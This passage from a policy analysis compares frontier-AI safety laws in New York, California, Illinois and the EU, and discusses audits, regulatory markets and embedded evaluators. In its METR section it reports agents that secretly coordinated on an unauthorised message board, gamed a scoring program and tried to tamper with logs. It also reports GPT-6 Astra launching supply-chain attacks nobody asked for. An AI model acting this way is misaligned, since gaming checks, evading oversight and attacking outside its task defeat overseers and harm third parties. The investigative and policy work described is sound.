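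The RAISE Act's bar on dangerous releases very probably did not survive the amendments, because they rewrote the law to match California's, which has no such bar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, and the definition of catastrophic risk is the same. New York may still have kept the bar, since the two laws differ elsewhere, as the law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

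The amended law applies from 1 January 2027 and gives large developers much the same duties as in California, including reporting critical safety incidents. The definition of these incidents in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* repeats California's condition about deception, so New York will have the same difficulty with an attack that injures nobody.

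The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the office will oversee the law and receive developers' safety reports, a role the original bill gave to the Attorney General. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the office can enforce some of the duties and the Attorney General others. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki, which adds that a developer pays $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure.

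The office can also write rules to implement the Act, which no California agency can do under SB 53. It could probably require all developers to report their test results in one format, or specify what a description of safeguards must contain. Either rule would make weak plans easier to spot. A rule that banned unreasonably risky releases would be much more vulnerable in court, because a developer could argue that the legislature had considered and removed that ban.

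### One weak framework in three capitals

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion publishes a four-page framework in 2027. In it, the company promises that its own staff will spend two days testing each model for biological risk. It counts a model as dangerous only if the model can create a new pathogen "without any human help", and promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" for any model that can. The framework briefly covers every subject that California's law lists. The company follows the framework exactly and describes it honestly, then releases a model that can guide an amateur through most of the work of creating a pathogen.

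California's Attorney General would have little to enforce, because the company has addressed all ten subjects and kept its promises. He might have a case if the company had advertised the model as safe after only two days of testing, but he could not penalise it under SB 53 for setting its threshold too high.

In New York, the company's framework would satisfy the same list. Officials at the new office could write rules requiring more detail and punish the company if it ignored them. Until those rules existed, they could do little more about the threshold than officials in California.

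Officials in Brussels could start with the threshold. If the company had signed the Code, they could ask how it measures "without any human help", what safety margin it used, and why it thinks a model that merely guides an amateur is acceptable. If the answers were poor, they could have a virologist test the model. With evidence that it helped amateurs, they could demand filters or further tests, and eventually order the company to withdraw the model. But this would take months, with the model already on sale, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

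| Question | Sacramento | Albany, from January 2027 | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides that the risk is acceptable? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Can an official object that the threshold is too high? | No | Not under the present text; a rule might require more explanation | Yes |
| Can an official test the model before deciding? | SB 53 gives no such power | The duties shared with California include no such test | Yes, with outside experts if needed |
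| Can an official order the model off the market? | No | Very probably not | Yes, in an extreme case |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €300 million for this company |

Only the officials in Brussels need to know whether the threshold is adequate. If they misjudge it, they might force a useful model off the market or leave a dangerous one on sale with their apparent approval.

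### Who decides what "appropriate" means

An official with this power still needs a standard against which to judge a company's safeguards. The Code repeatedly calls for "appropriate" measures, and a company can meet that requirement by following best practice. The glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and reduce the risk. If every leading company tested for biological risk in two days, a two-day test could become best practice. The companies would then have set the legal standard without any government decision. The effect might spread beyond Europe, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the Code may shape expectations for frontier AI elsewhere.

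A company that copied the best existing commitments would have scored three times the median in Stelling and colleagues' assessment of companies' frameworks, so it matters a great deal which practice an official chooses as the standard. An official who asks whether a company is about as careful as its rivals will accept something near the median, while one who asks whether any company has found a better way could demand much more, using only safeguards that companies have already committed to.

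The Code lets officials be demanding. Under the Code, an appropriate measure must be "suitable and necessary" for its purpose, and companies will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, which can be well ahead of what most of them do. Courts have also distinguished the state of the art from common practice in other industries. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply them. The judges needed evidence that the radios existed, were affordable and would have helped, but they did not need to know how to run a tug.

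For AI, that kind of evidence is much harder to find. A regulator that wants to reject a common safeguard has to show that it fails or that a better one works, and the companies hold most of the test results. Shortages of staff and access could do the most damage here. Officials who cannot run their own tests will tend to ask what other companies do, because they can answer that from the documents they have.

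There are also reasonable arguments for following industry practice. Developers know what others have built, and a company can plan around a standard that already exists. Hochul's complaint about specificity applies to any law that lets an official reject a safeguard without first saying what would be enough. A regulator could be wrong about the technology or give in to political pressure. Tech Policy Press notes the Trump administration's growing criticism of the EU's digital rules, and most of the companies concerned are American.

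The Commission could reduce both problems by publishing its reasons whenever it accepts or rejects a safeguard, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If it explained why a two-day biological test was inadequate, for example, other developers would know not to rely on one. Over time, these decisions would give companies the predictability they want, and the standard would no longer consist only of what companies had agreed among themselves.

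## Outside auditors, evaluators and government technical staff

An official who wants to reject a developer's safeguards needs evidence from someone other than the developer. Outsiders can check whether a company followed its written commitments, whether its test results are accurate, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Each check requires different knowledge, though people often call all three auditing.

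### Three checks on one filter

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until a filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. Its staff try 2,000 such requests, the filter blocks 1,985 of them (99.25 per cent), and the developer releases the model.

An auditor can use records and interviews to check whether the company ran the promised test before the release, ran it on the version that customers received, and counted every failure. A good accountant could do most of this after a few weeks of learning the vocabulary.

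To find out whether the 99.25 per cent is right, somebody has to test the filter again. Say an evaluator writes 2,000 new requests and the filter blocks only 1,900, or 95 per cent. The gap is 4.25 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.0075 × 0.9925 / 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.005

The gap is about eight times the standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Most likely the evaluator wrote harder requests, or the developer had tuned the filter on its own requests. The evaluator needs access to the model, some skill at getting round filters, and enough knowledge of biology to recognise a dangerous answer, but doesn't need to have trained a model.

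A filter that blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests may not be enough. Someone who tries 100 differently worded requests has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), if the attempts are independent. If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3 per cent per account. But an attacker can open more accounts, so the risk also depends on how well the company detects this. To judge whether the safeguards are adequate, evaluators, security specialists and biologists need to assess them together, estimating who would attack them and how much one answer would help. Somebody with the authority to do so must then decide how much risk is acceptable.

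### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that private firms do most of this work under government licence. When they wrote the paper, Gillian Hadfield had a post at OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI directly and are unlikely to acquire it, while industry standards bodies have the knowledge but no democratic authority to settle questions of value. Their scheme has five steps:

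1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets the company choose which one.
4. The regulator decides how to supervise its customers. It can write rules and fine companies that break them, or build software that monitors their systems directly.
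5. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. They are not supposed to compete by being lenient, because every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcomes.

Most of the technical work falls in the fourth step, but the scheme depends on the fifth. Suppose self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash once every million miles, and cars overseen by another crash twice every million miles. After 10 million miles each, officials would expect about 10 crashes under the first regulator and 20 under the second. The first regulator would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing 20 or more. If the cars drive on similar roads, an official who knows no engineering can tell which regulator is doing worse.

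Suppose two regulators supervise frontier developers, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent under one and 2 per cent under the other. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95 per cent under the first and 90 per cent under the second, so officials could learn almost nothing from results about which regulator was lax. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the knowledge the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

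The market might also be too small. Hadfield and Clark expect that a government could supervise 5 or 10 regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies. But they accept that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, since each regulator needs several customers. If three regulators shared five leading developers, a regulator with two customers could lose half its business by offending one.

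Hadfield and Clark use two cases from other industries to warn against governments relying on private judgments that they don't adequately check. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally oversaw them. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to oversee the checks on Boeing's 737 MAX, but had too little money to do it properly. Hadfield and Clark also worry about the opposite mistake, in which legislators respond to an accident by dictating the details themselves and companies stop taking the private regulators seriously.

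### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of SB 53, including the ten subjects that a framework must cover. Large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's section on frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

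That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor works partly from criteria the company wrote. She must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures, and recommend how to prevent them. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The act doesn't require her to assess whether the company's thresholds are too high or its safeguards too weak, so the developer with the four-page framework and the two-day biological test could receive a clean report every year.

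The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may lead the auditor to do more. If a developer says its filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, an auditor can hardly confirm that the developer complied without some idea of whether the figure is true. The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and she might argue that this includes the means to repeat a test. A cautious auditor could equally decide that checking the company's records is enough.

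The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't directly cover it. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. A company that missed the deadline could still pass its audit, unless it had promised in its framework to report on time.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. The legislature did not require anyone at the firm to have trained a frontier model.

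A developer may require an auditor to work on its premises and may restrict her from taking notes and from copying or keeping documents. These limits make sense for a file that would help someone steal a model. If the developer applied them to ordinary test records, the auditor would have trouble defending her conclusions a year later.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act exempts any unredacted copy the two offices hold from public records requests, which suggests that they may sometimes obtain one, but it gives them no clear right to demand it. State officials may therefore know less about the company than the auditor the company hired.

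Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the Attorney General can enforce the act's penalties, which reach $3 million per violation. Legislators amended the bill to clarify the auditor's qualifications and the audit's content, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. Some of those concerns may well have been sound, since a developer knows which documents are dangerous to copy. But Anthropic will probably be audited itself, so it also had an interest in how far the audit would go.

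### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one of their authors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework". Despite the headline, neither law requires a developer to hire anybody, and SB 53 still doesn't require audits.

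SB 813 creates a class of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must show that it can assess an AI system's risks, and must submit the tests, measures and methods it plans to use. The agency must also develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend an organisation, for example over conflicts of interest, careless records or poor security. If someone later sues a developer, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

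The bill was originally much closer to a regulatory market. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have approved private regulators, and developers whose models they certified would have been immune from some lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version with weaker protection, under which a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. The private regulator could also have withdrawn its certificate.

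A still later draft would have created a state commission on AI safety. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a draft under which auditors could have assessed models against an "advanced safety standard". BSA, a software trade group, wrote to legislators welcoming the 24 August amendments that removed the commission and its power to write standards, but it called the remaining scheme premature.

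Without those standards, California no longer has to decide what a safe model is, but it still has to decide whether an applicant's tests are good, which is hard for an official who has never run one. The agency must convene advisory working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may be useful because each has a reason to point out tests that make another's model look safer than it is, though they also share an interest in tests that all of them can pass.

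The second law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in evidence or access. This could be very useful, because a reader who learns that the auditor never saw the raw test results can judge how much to trust the conclusion. But the auditor must give the report to the company, which does not have to publish it.

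California requires registered auditors to keep the evidence for their findings for at least ten years. A firm that audited the same developer for both states might have to keep papers under California's rule that Illinois lets the developer take back.

### Who pays, and what independence means

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 also lets an assessor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses. Both laws forbid any payment that depends on the result. Illinois also bars an audit if the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other, and SB 813 calls for a check on whether the assessor is free of the company's control.

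AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on auditor independence. Auditors may not evaluate systems that they helped to design or operate, so a firm that built a developer's monitoring program could not audit that program. Anyone who had a major role in the audited work while at the developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. Accountants who follow their profession's own independence rules don't have to meet these requirements separately.

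These rules don't remove an auditor's main incentive to go easy on a developer, which is to keep its business. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer. A critical report won't reduce this year's fee, but the developer may hire another auditor next year, and the first would then lose $4 million over the next four years. A state could remove most of this pressure by assigning auditors itself or by making a developer keep the same one for a fixed term, even if the developer still paid the fees.

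The table compares these arrangements with an evaluator working inside the company.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer accept one? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, unless it has made a binding promise |
| Did it follow its plan? | Main purpose | Yes, if the developer orders an audit | Could check as the work happens |
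| Are its test results right? | Perhaps, if a public claim depends on them | An approved assessor could check | Could repeat the tests |
| Are its safeguards enough? | Outside the audit | An assessor could give an opinion | Could give an opinion |
| Who pays? | Developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement |

Federal law has no equivalent of the Illinois audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would license verification organisations. It also describes a Virginia law, SB 384, that orders a study of the subject. The Associated Press reported that a White House accord signed by six technology companies in September 2026 includes an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary.

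Prospects for more state audits are uncertain. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that the audit requirement in SB 1047, which SB 53 left out, could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The article also describes a December 2025 presidential order that discourages states from regulating AI.

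### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to Amodei's plan for independent evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Such evaluators could see things that a yearly audit misses. If a monitoring program fails in February, an auditor who arrives in December sees whatever records the company kept, while an evaluator already working there can ask for the logs the same day and watch the engineers work out what went wrong.

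An embedded evaluator could also pick up some builder expertise, because staff talk at work about failures that rarely appear in published frameworks. After a year inside two companies, an evaluator might know better than most of either company's own staff which safeguards tend to fail.

The same closeness can weaken an evaluator's judgment. Hadfield and Clark list overlapping professional networks among the subtler ways an industry captures its regulators. A person who eats lunch with the engineers every day may find it hard to write that their work is unsafe. The terms of the arrangement therefore matter, especially who appoints the evaluators, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and what happens if they object to a release.

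A company could make its pledge binding by writing it into the framework it publishes under SB 53. If the framework promised that a team of four evaluators would have access to every test, the Attorney General could sue the company for denying them access. The promise would bind the company only until it changed the framework.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

If only builders can judge frontier models, outsiders should struggle even when a company lets them in. OpenAI gave outsiders a hard case to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, which does not train frontier models, describes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand what the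 agents had done and why.

About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in separate sandboxes on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that they communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

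If all three investigators had spent eight hours a day reading for six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They must have relied heavily on samples, searches or software, and someone with good judgment had to decide what to look for.

OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Storing the answers somewhere safer can help if agents are trying to steal them, but it won't stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. In that case, the developer has to protect the scorer and reexamine what its training rewards.

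In about a week, three outsiders with access to the agents' messages and reasoning learned things that a legislature would want to know. This is good evidence against the strong version of the claim about builders. It is weaker evidence about adequacy, because the outsiders studied the agents' behaviour and did not certify that OpenAI's new safeguards would hold. The attempts to tamper with logs should also concern anyone who relies on compliance audits, because an auditor who works from records needs to know that the agents could not change them.

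### A government test of GPT-6 Astra

Governments can also employ evaluators directly. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that does not train frontier models, tested it on hacking tasks in a simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

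The comparison is useful because it measures a tendency as well as an ability. A model that can attack a supplier is dangerous if a criminal uses it, but one that does so without being told to is dangerous even if its user is careful. An official can see that the rate rose more than fourfold without knowing how OpenAI trained either model.

AISI depended on OpenAI for the test. OpenAI gave it the model before public release, with the classifiers that normally block hacking requests switched off, and a customer could not have arranged either. The result doesn't show how often the released version would behave this way, since its classifiers might stop many of the attacks. To judge whether the safeguards are enough, AISI would also need to test the model with the classifiers on, and somebody would have to decide what rate of this behavior is tolerable.

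### Access on the developer's terms

Greenblatt notes that OpenAI chose the period METR investigated by defining the scope of the incident as 7 to 13 July. If something important had happened on 5 July, the investigators might have missed it. METR says that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the report's conclusions, except those the report points out. That is reassuring about this report, but a different company could insist on more redactions.

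A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation criticised OpenAI for setting "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it for sufficiently serious incidents. METR itself made a milder proposal, The Decoder reports. Companies would log every case of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it.

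A legal right of access for outside investigators would help most with the companies that have the most to hide. An investigator who depends on an invitation has to consider whether a company will invite her back after a harsh report. She also sees only the companies willing to invite her, which may well be the more careful ones.

### Tests that are too easy

Outsiders can also lack adequate tests for the most capable models. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, METR could say only that this length was at least 16 hours, because it considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks.

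The difficulty is partly statistical. If a test set has only ten tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes six, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, so its true rate could be well below or well above half. Adding more long tasks takes a lot of work. If three skilled people each had to complete ten new 40-hour tasks to establish how long they take, they would need 1,200 hours in total.

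Developers, like outside evaluators, can lack good tests for what a model can do. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it had no definitive way to measure whether the model could work alone for long periods. A developer can gather some evidence that outsiders lack by watching its own staff use a model for months. But if nobody has a good test, the developer's assurance that a model falls below a threshold deserves less weight than its experience might suggest.

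### A small pool of specialists

Auditing and evaluation would not require many people. If ten developers each needed a team of six for three months of auditing a year, that would be 15 full-time jobs. A team of four embedded evaluators at each company would add 40 more. A government could pay for all 55 with a small share of its budget. Recruiting them is harder, because the developers want the same people and can usually pay more.

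The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, which calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, shows how closely connected this field is. Of the people who worked on it, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Chen has joined Cal OES, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but when a few dozen people write the policy studies, advise the companies and staff the agencies, an official seeking a second opinion may end up asking a former colleague of the person who gave the first.

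California's legislators had to weigh auditors' independence against the supply of specialists when they wrote AB 1405. An earlier version, reproduced by CalMatters, would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them only during the audit. An auditor can therefore join the company as soon as the audit ends, which gives her a reason to be lenient with a possible employer. But the longer ban might have led some of the best specialists to refuse to audit at all.
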